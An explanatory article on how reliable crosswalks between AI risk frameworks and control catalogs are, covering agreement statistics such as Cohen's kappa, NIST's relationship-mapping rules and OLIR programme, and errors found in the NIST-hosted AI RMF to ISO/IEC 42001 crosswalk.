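# How reliable are crosswalks between AI risk frameworks and control catalogs

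## What AI crosswalks connect, and how their reliability can be measured

A crosswalk, or mapping, is a table of links between the elements of two documents. The maker of the table chooses what counts as an element, such as a clause of a standard, a safeguard, a risk, an attack technique, or a legal duty. In AI governance, the documents are mostly frameworks for managing the risks of AI systems and catalogs of safeguards, called controls. Suppose a company follows the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and also wants certification under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. A crosswalk shows which parts of the standard correspond to which parts of the framework, so the company doesn't have to do the same work twice.

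There are many such tables. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* web page lists a dozen entries for the AI framework alone, from organizations including Microsoft and a Singaporean government agency. Every row in them is a judgement that someone else might have made differently. How far a user can rely on a row depends first on what kinds of things it connects.

### The documents and their elements

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. Its elements are outcomes, which describe an organisation that manages AI risk well. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups them under four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which are divided into 19 categories and then 72 subcategories: 19 under Govern, 18 under Map, 22 under Measure and 13 under Manage. For example, the outcome in Measure 2.11 is that the system's fairness and bias have been evaluated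 and the results documented. The subcategory does not specify which metric to use or what result would be good enough. NIST also says that the actions are not a checklist and that organisations may select only some of the subcategories, so two companies can truthfully report that they use the AI RMF while working on different parts of it.

Version 1.0 of the AI RMF is still current, but NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, which includes news from April 2026, carries a notice that a revision is under way. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) page, the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Of the framework's 72 subcategories, the most likely to be affected are Govern 3.1, on decisions informed by a diverse team, and Map 1.2, which mentions demographic diversity.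 If they change, any crosswalk with rows for them would need updating. Users will be able to tell from the version number how large the revision is, because *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) specifies that a minor revision becomes 1.1 and a major one changes the first digit.

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes through which an organisation governs its AI. Accredited bodies certify organisations against it. CEN, the European standards committee, adopted the text without modification in March 2026. The standard contains two kinds of element that crosswalks often place side by side. Clauses 4 to 10 are requirements on matters such as leadership, planning and internal audit, and any organisation seeking certification must follow them, according to IAPP's *ISO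 standard offers AI Management System template*. Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives, and the organisation has some choice over which to apply. It records the controls it considers necessary in a "statement of applicability", which justifies each inclusion or exclusion.

What a reader can infer from a company's certificate depends on whether the crosswalk links an AI RMF subcategory to a clause or to an Annex A control. If it links to a clause, an auditor has checked that clause at any certified company. If it links to an Annex A control, the company may have excluded that control, and only the statement of applicability will show whether it did.

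The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes lists of risks. Its volunteers have long published a "top ten" of security weaknesses in web applications, and it now publishes similar lists for AI. The 2025 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers software built on large language models, begins with prompt injection, in which text supplied to a model overrides what its operator intended. Some of the listed risks require an attacker, but others, such as misinformation, can arise without one.

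MITRE ATLAS deals only with attackers. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, built it as a companion to ATT&CK, its widely used catalog of how intruders behave in computer networks. ATLAS lists tactics, which are an attacker's goals at each stage, and techniques, which are ways to reach them, along with mitigations and case studies. The tactics include gaining access to a model and preparing the attack, for instance by training a stand-in model to rehearse on. The consultancy Thoughtworks recommends ATLAS for threat modelling in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), arguing that teams without a shared vocabulary overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise.

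ATLAS also grows quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 26 mitigations in the September 2025 data. In May 2026 Cunningham (2026), of MITRE, announced further techniques, mitigations and case studies, developed with industry partners. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* lists 16 tactics and roughly 101 techniques in that month's release, or about 170 with sub-techniques. EC-Council, a certification company, reports 170 techniques and 35 mitigations. The two technique counts do not conflict, because EC-Council's includes sub-techniques, but a crosswalk can look more or less complete depending on which count its maker used. A crosswalk that covered all 112 techniques and sub-techniques in September 2025 would have missed about a third of those in ATLAS by the following May.

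A control catalog is a list of safeguards that an organisation can put in place and have assessed. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 is a short one. The AI Controls Matrix of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has 243 control objectives. NIST keeps a large general catalog for information systems, Special Publication 800-53, and is preparing overlays that adapt it to securing AI systems. The Secure Controls Framework is a catalog whose publisher maps it to other organisations' documents, including the AI RMF. In the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), each row links two elements and gives a relationship type and a score for how closely they correspond.

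### Links between unlike things

If one catalog requires two-factor login for administrators and another requires it for all staff, the two controls are easy to compare because both tell an organisation what to do and differ only in scope. An organisation that meets the broader control also meets the narrower one, so evidence for the broader control works for both, but evidence about administrators alone does not satisfy the broader control.

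A control is a means to an outcome, so one outcome can depend on several controls. For example, Manage 2.4 in the AI RMF is the outcome that an organisation has mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to disengage or deactivate an AI system that departs from its intended use. A written shutdown procedure, monitoring that detects the departure, and training for the person who has to act on it all help achieve this. Two careful mappers reading the same text might stop at different points, with one linking only the procedure and the other linking half a dozen controls.

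When a crosswalk links a control to an attack technique, the control is supposed to prevent the technique, detect it or limit the damage. Whether it succeeds depends on the system and the attacker. An attack technique is not a requirement that an organization can comply with, so there is no evidence of compliance to transfer between the two.

Links that join a technique or a security risk directly to an outcome are even looser. For example, most people would rightly accept a link between prompt injection and Measure 2.7, the outcome that someone has evaluated and documented the system's security and resilience. A team that tests its chatbot for prompt injection, finds it highly vulnerable and reports this honestly has done what Measure 2.7 describes, even if the chatbot remains just as vulnerable. Fixing the problem belongs to other subcategories, under Manage.

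Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, argues that control-by-control tables also hide differences between whole documents. Dhiman compares NIST's AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 with the EU AI Act, the European Union's binding law on AI, and finds that they differ in legal status, in what they govern and in how they conceive of risk. NIST defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it much more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty". Under the AI Act, a system's risk tier depends largely on whether its intended purpose appears on a list in the law. A row that matches "risk assessment" in one document to "risk assessment" in another can therefore be correct about the wording even though the two assessments would classify the same system differently. Dhiman's article is a conceptual study of documents, without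 field tests, but readers can check this argument by comparing the definitions.

### What people use crosswalks for

The simplest use of a crosswalk is finding text. For example, a compliance officer who knows the AI RMF might use one to find where ISO/IEC 42001 deals with third-party suppliers, and a wrong link would waste a few minutes.

Reusing evidence is a more demanding use of a crosswalk. An organisation collects a policy or test report once and files it against several frameworks. Dhiman aims for a single control library and evidence base of this kind, because companies otherwise tend to handle certification, internal risk management and legal compliance separately, each with its own inventory and risk register. Reuse works only if the link is correct and the evidence is broad enough in scope, as with the two login controls.

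People also use crosswalks to find gaps. They compare a company's existing controls with a new framework and look for elements that have no matching control. A false link is a more serious error here than a missing one, because it hides a real gap and nobody investigates. A missing link leads someone to build a safeguard the company already has, which is annoying, but they will probably discover the mistake.

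The most demanding use of a crosswalk is to claim coverage, as when a supplier tells a customer that its ISO/IEC 42001 programme covers most of the AI RMF. When NIST lists a crosswalk, it does not imply that it endorses the other document or that either document comprehensively covers the other.

### Four separate questions

Calling a crosswalk reliable can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

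**Inter-rater agreement** is the extent to which people who map the same elements independently arrive at the same links. Measuring it requires at least two mappers who have not seen each other's work. A committee that discusses each row before publishing may produce a useful consensus, but its table doesn't show how much the members initially disagreed.

**Validity** is whether the links are correct. Agreement between mappers doesn't establish it, because two mappers who both match on shared words will agree and make the same mistakes. Validity is hard to check because there is seldom an authoritative crosswalk to compare against. Voicu (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, notes that no trusted source has issued one between the AI Controls Matrix and NIST's frameworks, and that the mapping requires judgement. A panel of experts or a second mapping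 made by a different method can serve as the reference instead, but both also rely on judgement.

**Coverage** is the share of one document's elements that have at least one link to the other document, so it depends on which document is measured. A table that links each of the 38 Annex A controls to exactly one AI RMF subcategory covers 100% of Annex A but at most 38 of the 72 AI RMF subcategories, or 53%. Coverage also depends on which elements are counted. A table that links every top-level ATLAS technique but no sub-techniques covers 100% of ATLAS if only top-level techniques count, and about 59% if sub-techniques count too. Coverage is the easiest of the four measures to inflate, because a mapper can raise it by accepting vaguer links.

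A crosswalk maps one document to another and contains no information about any organisation, so it can't show whether anyone has implemented the controls. Even controls that are in place may not always change risk as people intended or assumed, according to a note in ISO/IEC 42001's definition of a control. Only an assessment of the organisation and its systems can show whether its controls are in place and working.

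False assurance is unwarranted confidence, based on a link in a table, that a requirement is met or a risk is controlled. It usually arises when a reader mistakes the answer to one of these questions for the answer to another, most often by treating coverage as proof of implementation.

### Measuring agreement

Agreement has the best-developed statistics of the four, but it also has the most misleading one, percent agreement. This is the share of decisions on which two mappers agree. In a crosswalk, the natural decision is a yes or no for each possible pair of elements, and nearly all the answers are no.

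In an invented example, two mappers independently link ten risks, the length of an OWASP list, to the 72 subcategories of the AI RMF. There are 10 × 72 = 720 possible pairs. Each mapper marks 40 links, and they have 20 in common.

| | Mapper B links | Mapper B leaves blank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper A links | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Mapper A leaves blank | 20 | 660 | 680 |
| Total | 40 | 680 | 720 |

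The two mappers link the same 20 pairs and leave the same 660 blank, so percent agreement is 680/720, or 94.4%. Agreement is this high even though each mapper left out half of the other's links.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each mapper linked pairs at random at their own overall rate. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and a negative value is worse than chance. In the example, each mapper links 40/720 of the pairs, about 5.6%. By chance, both would link a given pair with probability 0.0556², or 0.003, and both would leave it blank with probability 0.9444², or 0.892. Adding these probabilities gives a $p_e$ of 0.895, so the mappers would agree on 89.5% of pairs by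 chance alone. Kappa is then (0.944 − 0.895)/(1 − 0.895), about 0.47.

Overlap is a simpler measure that ignores the pairs neither mapper linked. It is the number of links both mappers made divided by all the different links either made. The two mappers made 60 different links between them and shared 20, so their overlap is 33%.

Changing the example a little shows how much work the empty cells are doing in the first figure.

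| Invented case | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 links each, 20 shared, 720 pairs | 94.4% | 0.47 | 33% |
| 40 links each, none shared, 720 pairs | 88.9% | −0.06 | 0% |
| Mapper A makes 40 links, mapper B hands in an empty table | 94.4% | 0 | 0% |
| 40 links each, 20 shared, 2,430 pairs | 98.4% | 0.49 | 33% |

Mappers who share no links still agree on almost nine pairs in ten. A mapper who does no work and records no links reaches the same 94.4% agreement as a conscientious one. In the last row, the mappers link the ten risks to a catalog of 243 control objectives, the size of the AI Controls Matrix, and make as many links as before. Percent agreement rises to 98.4% only because there are more blanks to agree on. Voicu describes the same problem in a task where each control gets one category. If 60% of the controls belong to a single category, a classifier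 that always gives that category scores 60% without distinguishing between controls. In a link table, the most common category is "no link", which here accounts for over 94% of pairs.

Kappa is a much better guide, but it also needs careful interpretation. Voicu calls a kappa of 0.4 near-random, which seems too harsh for tables like these. The two invented mappers have a kappa of 0.47 and share 20 links, where random scattering would give them about two, so they are plainly responding to something in the texts. Still, mapper B would reject half of the 40 links in mapper A's table, which makes the table a weak basis for reusing evidence. Voicu also offers a better yardstick, the level of agreement between qualified people on the same task. If human analysts reach only a moderate kappa, the texts are probably ambiguous, and it makes little sense to demand near-perfect agreement from anyone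 else, or from a language model.

Kappa also depends on which pairs are included in the calculation. If someone drops every pair that neither mapper linked and computes kappa on the remaining 60, it falls from 0.47 to −0.5, even though the links are the same. A published kappa therefore means little without the number of pairs and the rule for choosing them. It should also come with a margin of error. The usual large-sample formula gives the invented example a 95% interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.63, which is probably too narrow because the formula treats the 720 decisions as independent. In practice, a mapper who misreads one risk can get a whole row of 72 decisions wrong.

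Fleiss' kappa (1971) measures agreement among more than two mappers. For each pair of elements, it uses the share of possible pairs of mappers who made the same decision. With three mappers, the share is 1 if all three agree and 1/3 if one dissents. The average of these shares replaces $p_o$, and chance agreement is calculated from the pooled rate of linking across all mappers. The formula is otherwise the same. Voicu suggests treating a language model as one rater among several people, which this statistic allows. If mappers also record relationship types, those types can replace yes and no as the labels for kappa. Strength scores need a statistic that counts 7 and 8 as a smaller disagreement than 2 and 9.

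None of these figures measures validity, but a low one limits how valid the tables can be. If every pair of elements has a single right answer, one of the two hypothetical mappers is wrong on each of the 40 pairs where they differ. Together they have made at least 40 errors, so at least one of their tables contains 20 or more. Often, though, many of the pairs have no single right answer because nobody told the mappers what "corresponds to" meant. In that case, the first fix is to define what counts as a link before anyone starts mapping.

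## NIST's rules for recording how two documents relate

NIST has a method for deciding what a link between two documents means before mapping them. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) describe it in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477). They wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy documents, and NIST expects people to follow it when they submit mappings to its publications in those fields. They think it should work for other subjects too, so it is a reasonable standard for judging AI crosswalks.

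NIST's rules start from the observation that many published mappings never state how two elements relate. NIST gives the example of a table that links a standard's identity governance control to AC-2, the account management control in its SP 800-53 catalog. The two controls might be equivalent or merely overlap, or one might help achieve the other, be a prerequisite for it, or be a component of it. Whoever made the table probably had one of these relationships in mind, but the user has to guess which. The table still saves a little time by pointing to passages that may be relevant, but the user has to read both in context to work out how they relate.

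NIST asks mappers to add three steps to their existing process. They first document what the mapping is for, then choose a style for describing relationships, and finally evaluate the pairs of elements.

### Stating the purpose

A statement of purpose, which NIST calls a use case, can be as short as one sentence. It should normally cover five assumptions:

- who will use the mapping, and what they already know
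- why they would want it
- which types of element it links, and at what level of detail
- which direction it runs in, if that isn't obvious
- how exhaustive it is

In one of NIST's sample use cases, security chiefs, risk officers and assessors need to know how meeting the requirements of one standard helps satisfy the recommendations of another. A mapper following this use case would not link two passages on the same topic if complying with one didn't help satisfy the other.

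How detailed a mapping should be depends partly on how much work it would take. SP 800-53 groups its controls into 20 families, and some controls have enhancements beneath them. Linking a product's security functions to the 20 families is quick but usually less valuable than linking them to individual controls. Mapping a document with 1,000 low-level elements may take far longer than is practical, and may give users detail they don't want.

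Scarfone and colleagues think an exhaustive mapping is unnecessary in most cases. They recommend recording the strongest direct relationships, because including every indirect or tenuous one would create so many links that the table would lose its value. This advice would help with the AI RMF outcome on shutting down a misbehaving system, where two mappers might stop at different points. Both could judge from the use case how far to go, but they would still have to decide exactly which relationships count as the strongest, because NIST gives no cut-off.

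Leaving out weak links also makes gaps harder to identify. In a selective table, an element with no link may have no counterpart in the other document, or it may have several weak ones that the mapper chose to omit. Readers can learn of this ambiguity only from the statement of exhaustiveness.

### Choosing how to describe a link

NIST defines four relationship styles and lists them roughly from the most subjective to the most objective.

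| Style | What a row records | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Concept crosswalk | Two elements are related, with no further detail | Pointing readers to more information, or linking very different types of element |
| Supportive relationship mapping | One element helps achieve the other, and sometimes whether it is necessary | Linking similar elements, or different ones with a strong connection |
| Set theory relationship mapping | How the content of two elements overlaps, and on what basis | Comparing similar documents, such as two versions of a standard |
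| Structural relationship mapping | One element is part of another in a document's own hierarchy | Recording a framework's functions, categories and subcategories |

Structural mapping is fully objective because it copies an existing hierarchy. Any two people would record that Measure 2.11 belongs to Measure in the AI RMF. But most users of a crosswalk want to know how the AI RMF relates to another framework, which structural mapping doesn't show, and every style that does show it requires judgement.

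A concept crosswalk takes the least work to make, and NIST suggests it for mappers with few resources or as a first draft of a more detailed mapping. Anyone can turn a more detailed mapping into a concept crosswalk by deleting the extra columns, but adding that detail to a concept crosswalk requires reading the texts again.

In a supportive mapping, element A "supports" element B if applying A, alone or together with other elements, helps achieve B in whole or in part. "Is supported by" is the reverse. Two elements are "identical" if they have exactly the same wording and "equivalent" if they have the same meaning in different words. They are "contrary" if parts of them contradict each other. Recording contradictions is useful because a crosswalk without relationship types would show a conflict the same way as a match. The last type is "no relationship".

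"Supports" is a very broad term. A control that does a twentieth of the work supports an outcome just as much as one that does nearly all of it. Mappers can narrow it with one of three optional properties:

- **Example of** means that A is one way to achieve B, but an organisation could achieve B without it.
- **Integral to** means that A is a component of B, so an organisation can't achieve B without it.
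- **Precedes** means that A is a prerequisite for B but not a part of it.

NIST illustrates these with a certificate authority, a service that signs digital certificates for devices. It records signing certificates as an "example of" how to manage credentials, since other ways exist, and as "integral to" another outcome, that an organisation ties identities to credentials. But NIST's explanation beside the second entry is conditional, because the certificate does this if the device uses a particular type of signed certificate. "Integral to" may be right within the project that NIST was mapping. A mapper thinking about organisations in general could reasonably have written "example of", and a user would then conclude that the certificate authority is not necessary.

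These styles also don't fit every AI crosswalk. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that the styles offer no way to map a technology's components to threats and countermeasures. "Supports" doesn't suit a link between a control and an attack technique such as prompt injection, because controls aren't meant to help attacks succeed. NIST invites people with such cases to discuss a custom style. Mappers can also borrow from SKOS or SSSOM, two standards for recording links between vocabularies. NIST is wary of adding many more relationship types because the differences between them may be subtle and mappers would have to think harder to choose one. Extra types would presumably also give mappers more opportunities to disagree.

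### Two correct answers for the same pair

Set theory mapping looks the most precise of the styles for comparing two documents. It has five relationship types:

- **Equal:** A and B have the same content, though not necessarily the same words.
- **Subset of:** B contains everything in A and more.
- **Superset of:** A contains everything in B and more.
- **Intersects with:** A and B overlap, but each contains something the other lacks.
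- **No relationship:** A and B have no content in common.

These types can show which way evidence transfers. In the two-factor login example, the rule for administrators is a subset of the rule for all staff. "Intersects with" is much less informative, because the overlap could be almost everything or almost nothing. NIST provides automatic conversions from the other overlapping types to supportive ones, with "equal" becoming "equivalent" and "subset of" becoming "supports (integral to)". It provides none for "intersects with", because knowing that two elements overlap doesn't show how they overlap.

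For this reason NIST recommends set theory mainly for documents where relatively few pairs merely intersect. That probably excludes many AI crosswalks. The AI RMF and Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 come from different organisations, and the AI RMF lists outcomes while Annex A lists controls, so a mapper would probably write "intersects with" for many pairs.

Each set theory row also needs a rationale, which is the basis the mapper used to compare the two elements. The mapper compares only their wording in a syntactic comparison, their meaning in a semantic one, and the results of putting them into practice in a functional one.

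NIST's example shows how much this choice matters. Its Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) and Privacy Framework share much of their wording. In PR.AC-1, an outcome in version 1.1 of the CSF, an organisation issues, manages, verifies, revokes and audits identities and credentials for "authorized devices, users and processes". PR.AC-P1 in the Privacy Framework differs only in its ending, "authorized individuals, processes, and devices".

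If a mapper compares the wording, PR.AC-1 intersects with PR.AC-P1, because PR.AC-1 contains "users" and PR.AC-P1 contains "individuals". If the mapper compares the meaning, the outcomes are equal when the two documents use those words for the same people. PR.AC-1 is a subset of PR.AC-P1 if all users are individuals but some individuals are not users. NIST's published mapping lists the rationale as semantic and the relationship as equal.

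Two mappers can therefore disagree without either making a mistake. If one compared wording and the other compared meaning, the rationale column shows why they disagree. If both compared meaning but understood "individuals" differently, the table shows why only if they wrote down how they read the word.

The rationale also changes from row to row. The four rows that Scarfone and colleagues reproduce from the mapping between the two frameworks use all three rationales. A reader who counts the "intersects with" entries without checking the rationale column would be combining relationships that were judged on different grounds.

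*National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Barrett, Keller and colleagues, 2024) gives mappers two pieces of advice on choosing a rationale, and they can conflict. The first is generally to choose the strictest rationale that applies, with syntactic ranked strictest and functional least strict. The second is to choose the rationale and relationship that maximise an optional score for the strength of the link. For PR.AC-1, the first favours comparing the wording, and hence "intersects with", whereas the second favours "equal". Choosing the stronger claim to break ties may make mappers more consistent, but it also makes documents look more alike.

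Mappers may also disagree about the direction of the comparison. In NIST's published rows, "superset of" means that the element in the CSF, the document being mapped to, contains the Privacy Framework element. But Barrett and colleagues describe the field as comparing the second document's element with the first's. A mapper who took that description literally could record "subset of" for the same pair and mean the same thing.

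These rules affect what an agreement figure would measure. Suppose two mappers link the same 40 pairs, but one labels every pair "equal" and the other labels every pair "intersects with". They agree completely on which elements to link but never on the relationship type. For a fair test of the types, both mappers would need the same rationale and the same direction before they started.

The answer for PR.AC-1 also applies only to particular editions. The successor to PR.AC-1 in CSF 2.0 covers credentials for "authorized users, services, and hardware", and mentions managing them but not verifying, revoking or auditing them. NIST (2026) announced plans to finish a new version of the Privacy Framework that realigns it with CSF 2.0. Someone will have to judge the pair again using the new wording.

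### Evaluating the pairs

Once mappers have a use case and a style, Scarfone and colleagues recommend starting with a representative sample of the mapping and asking other experts to review it. The sample can expose problems with the use case or the style while they are still easy to fix. Review also helps reduce individual bias and inconsistency.

This is the closest the method comes to a test of agreement. NIST doesn't specify the number of experts or the size of the sample, and it doesn't ask reviewers to map the sample themselves before they see the proposed answers. A reviewer who sees "equal" beside two nearly identical sentences may find it reasonable, even if they would have written "subset of" if the cell had been empty.

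Some of NIST's practical tips would probably still improve agreement. One is to write each link as a full sentence, such as "this function is one way of achieving that control", which forces mappers to decide what relationship they are claiming. Another is to examine pairs in the opposite direction, which sometimes reveals relationships they missed. Mappers can also put the strongest links in one mapping and weaker ones in another. Scarfone and colleagues tell them to record the reason for every link so that other experts can evaluate it.

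Even a well-documented relationship type is hard to apply across mappings, because each mapping has its own purpose and its makers have their own assumptions. Scarfone and colleagues therefore warn readers not to assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C. This matters to anyone who relates two documents through a third.

### What NIST checks before listing a mapping

NIST publishes mappings through its National Online Informative References (OLIR) programme. In OLIR, the focal document is the NIST publication that others map to, and the reference document is the one they map from. Anyone with the relevant expertise can submit a mapping, including a single person. NIST's *Online Informative References Submissions* (2020) page, updated in November 2026, still directs developers to the February 2024 guidance by Barrett and colleagues and lets them choose among the concept crosswalk,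 supportive and set theory styles.

The developer of a mapping requests an account, signs a participation agreement, fills in a template, enters the mapping in NIST's submission tool, and posts it on a public website. NIST then screens the submission for completeness and accuracy and opens it to public comment for 30 days. The developer has another 30 days to respond to the comments. NIST may consult independent experts, for example if it lacks the expertise to judge whether the developer has dealt with a comment properly. Once the issues are settled, NIST marks the mapping as final, and the developer maintains it from then on.

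None of these steps requires two people to map the documents independently, and the template has no field for a measure of agreement. One person could map two documents alone, receive no comments, and have the result listed as final, though the lack of comments might mean either that everyone agreed or that nobody checked. Public comment can catch errors, but the commenters have already seen the developer's answers.

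Whether NIST has made or validated the links depends on who owns the reference document. Keller, Quinn and colleagues (2024), in *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program*, a companion overview with the same main title, distinguish "bilateral" from "unilateral" mappings. In a bilateral mapping, NIST owns both documents and either made the links or validated them and reached agreement with the developer. A mapping is unilateral if someone else owns the reference document, and NIST has not validated the developer's assertions. A third party's mapping from ISO/IEC 42001 to a NIST publication would be unilateral.

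This makes the word "validated" easy to misread. According to NIST's *Informative Reference Catalog* page, the agency has validated all the data there against the submission requirements. For a unilateral mapping, that means the file follows the rules, not that the links are correct. NIST's FAQ for the programme says that the mappings come with no guarantees or endorsements and that users must do their own due diligence. Keller and colleagues add that using a mapping doesn't demonstrate compliance with either document.

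Vendors may make a listing sound more impressive than it is. In an April 2026 press release, *AI Governance Architecture Listed in NIST Catalog* (ACCESS Newswire, 2026), the maker of an AI governance product announced that it was "officially cataloged as a NIST Informative Reference". This can be true, since the programme accepts mappings of products. But the catalog includes drafts as well as final mappings, and the participation agreement forbids developers to imply that taking part amounts to an endorsement.

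Keller and colleagues recognise that people comparing documents by hand reach inconsistent results because their opinions differ. The programme therefore gives everyone published mappings to start from, which avoids a great deal of duplicated work. It also makes users more consistent with one another, but only because they are copying the same person's judgement. If the catalog holds several mappings of the same two documents, Keller and colleagues generally advise users to favour bilateral ones and those by the document's owner. Comparing the mappings would be more informative because it would show how far their makers agree.

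### How much of the reasoning reaches the reader

The main strength of NIST's method is transparency. A reader who knows the purpose, relationship type and rationale behind a link can challenge it, and two mappers who disagree can find out why. The submission template requires only part of this information. Its summary and target audience fields are optional, even though Scarfone and colleagues regard the use case as the only source of context for a concept crosswalk. In a set theory mapping, the required "rationale" is a single word, such as "semantic". The mapper's reasoning, for instance that "users" and "individuals" mean the same people, goes in a comments field that NIST strongly encourages developers to complete but doesn't require. For supportive mappings, Barrett and colleagues list a written explanation as required in one place and optional in another.

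The template requires developers to state whether a mapping is "comprehensive", which means only that every element of the reference document maps to the focal document. If the AI RMF were the focal document, a table that linked each Annex A control to one subcategory would count as comprehensive, even though it would cover at most about half of the subcategories.

Even full documentation wouldn't show whether a second mapper would agree. For example, *AppSec Core* (2026), an open model of secure software development, gives a reason for each row in its mappings to outside sources, and one curator reviewed the mappings. In a check of 138 pairs, they did much better than a baseline with the linked items shuffled, which is good evidence that the links aren't arbitrary. But the developers acknowledge that they have had no independent expert review, partly for lack of funding, and have not measured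 agreement between raters. They say their most important next step is an independent review of a sample, with a measure of agreement.

NIST applies fewer checks to crosswalks to the AI RMF than to mappings in the OLIR catalog. It lists the crosswalks on a separate page and sets three conditions. The other resource must be freely available online, the crosswalk must accurately reflect the contents of the AI RMF, and it must not advertise a product or service. NIST staff check submissions against these conditions, none of which concerns a use case, a relationship type or a rationale. The accuracy condition applies only to the AI RMF, so a crosswalk could meet it and still misrepresent the other document.

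## The NIST-hosted crosswalk from the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001

The NIST-hosted crosswalk from the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001 is a two-column table. The left column contains the text of each AI RMF subcategory, and the right column lists the numbers and titles of the matching parts of the standard. All 72 subcategories have at least one match, and there are about 280 matches in total, an average of just under four per subcategory. Four subcategories have only one match, while Govern 4.3, on testing, incidents and information sharing, has nine.

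The table has no relationship types, so under NIST's rules it is a concept crosswalk. It also has no introduction and no explanation of who should use it, what counts as a match or how its makers chose the links.

### Who made it, and from which text

NIST credits Microsoft with providing the table. The file has no named author or date, and its entry is the only undated one on NIST's list. The flyer for a September 2023 workshop, INCITS/NIST's *AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management System Crosswalk* (2023), gives some idea of who was involved in the wider effort. INCITS is a US committee for information technology standards. The speakers came from NIST, Microsoft, Google, Intel, Amazon Web Services and several other organisations. They may have discussed the table in detail, but the flyer doesn't indicate that any of them wrote or checked its rows.

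The right column is headed "ISO/IEC FDIS 42001" (FDIS means final draft international standard). The draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), is dated 22 September 2023, six days before the workshop. National members voted on it from October to December, and ISO/IEC published the standard on 18 December. The table therefore probably dates from autumn 2023, and nobody has updated its heading since.

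The crosswalk refers to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, but the published standard has the same clause and annex numbers, so users can look up the table's references without converting them. One annex title changed slightly. In B.5.4, which covers the impact on "individuals and groups of individuals", ISO/IEC changed the "and" to "or" for publication, and the table still has the draft wording.

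The only requirement in clauses 4 and 5 that was not in the ISO/IEC draft is in clause 4.1, on understanding the organisation and its context. An organisation must now determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. The crosswalk links clause 4.1 to four subcategories, none of which is about the environment. It links the AI RMF's outcome on environmental impact, Measure 2.12, only to two annex items. Someone mapping from the published standard might add clause 4.1 to that row. The link would be weak, since an organisation could decide that climate change isn't relevant and do nothing more, but nobody working from the draft could have considered it.

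### References that contradict themselves

Three entries in the table have a number that belongs to one part of the standard and a title that belongs to another.

| AI RMF subcategory | Entry in the crosswalk | What the number refers to | Where the title belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 3.2, roles in human oversight | B.3.2 Management review inputs | AI roles and responsibilities | 9.3.2 |
| Map 1.4, business value | B.2.2 Customers | AI policy | B.10.4 |
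| Map 1.5, risk tolerances | 6.1.1 Objective | General | B.6.1.1 |

Later renumbering can't explain these errors, because all the numbers and titles involved are the same in the draft and the published standard. For Govern 3.2 and Map 1.5, the number is almost certainly right, since it leads to text on the same subject as the subcategory. Map 1.4 is harder to settle because an AI policy and a company's relationship with its customers could both bear on the business value of an AI system. A person who searches by title will end up with a different link from a program that imports the numbers, and either link could be the intended one.

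The crosswalk also has smaller slips. Govern 5.2 appears in two separate rows with different links, and Manage 1.1 lists the same item twice. One of the four links for Measure 2.1 may also be a mistake. Measure 2.1 is about documenting test sets, metrics and testing tools, but the link is to B.8.4, on communicating incidents. The number and title match, so the link could be deliberate, or someone could have copied the wrong line. The crosswalk doesn't include a rationale that would settle the question.

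These errors are few among 280 links, and most users would notice them. But anyone comparing the entries with the standard's table of contents would have found the mismatched titles in about an hour. Probably nobody did this before publication, let alone the much harder work of checking whether the links are correct.

### Four rows read closely

The link from **Map 1.5** to clause 6.1.1 is well supported. Map 1.5 calls for an organisation to determine and document its risk tolerances. Clause 6.1.1 requires an organisation to establish and maintain criteria that help distinguish acceptable from unacceptable AI risks. A mapper comparing meanings could reasonably call Map 1.5 a subset of the clause, which also covers other matters, such as planning how to address risks. A stricter mapper would choose "intersects with", because the clause requires records of the actions taken on risks but doesn't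 explicitly require the criteria to be written down. An organisation that meets the clause has little left to do for Map 1.5 except document its tolerances.

**Govern 1.6** is the outcome that an organisation has mechanisms to inventory its AI systems and allocates resources to those mechanisms according to its risk priorities. NIST explains in the Playbook, its companion guidance to the framework, that an inventory should let an organisation answer questions such as how many models it has deployed. Inventories usually cover every model, because a partial one may be much less useful.

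The crosswalk links this outcome to five items in Annex B, one on documenting resources in general and four on documenting data, tools, computing and people. The computing item, as reproduced by the consultancy AvISO, includes whether hardware is on the premises or in the cloud and what network and storage an AI system needs. This information describes what goes into an AI system, so a company could record it carefully for the three systems it knows about without discovering that its sales team is using a fourth.

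The best argument for the links is that resource records would be useful entries in an inventory. Under NIST's supportive style, that would make the relationship "supports". "Integral to" would be too strong, because an organisation can list its AI systems without knowing what hardware they run on. The dependence arguably runs more in the other direction, since an organisation has to know that a system exists before it can document the system's resources. The mapper may have matched the word "resourced" in Govern 1.6 with "Resources for AI systems", the title of that part of Annex B. But Govern 1.6 is about funding and staffing the inventory, while the annex is about the resources that AI systems use.

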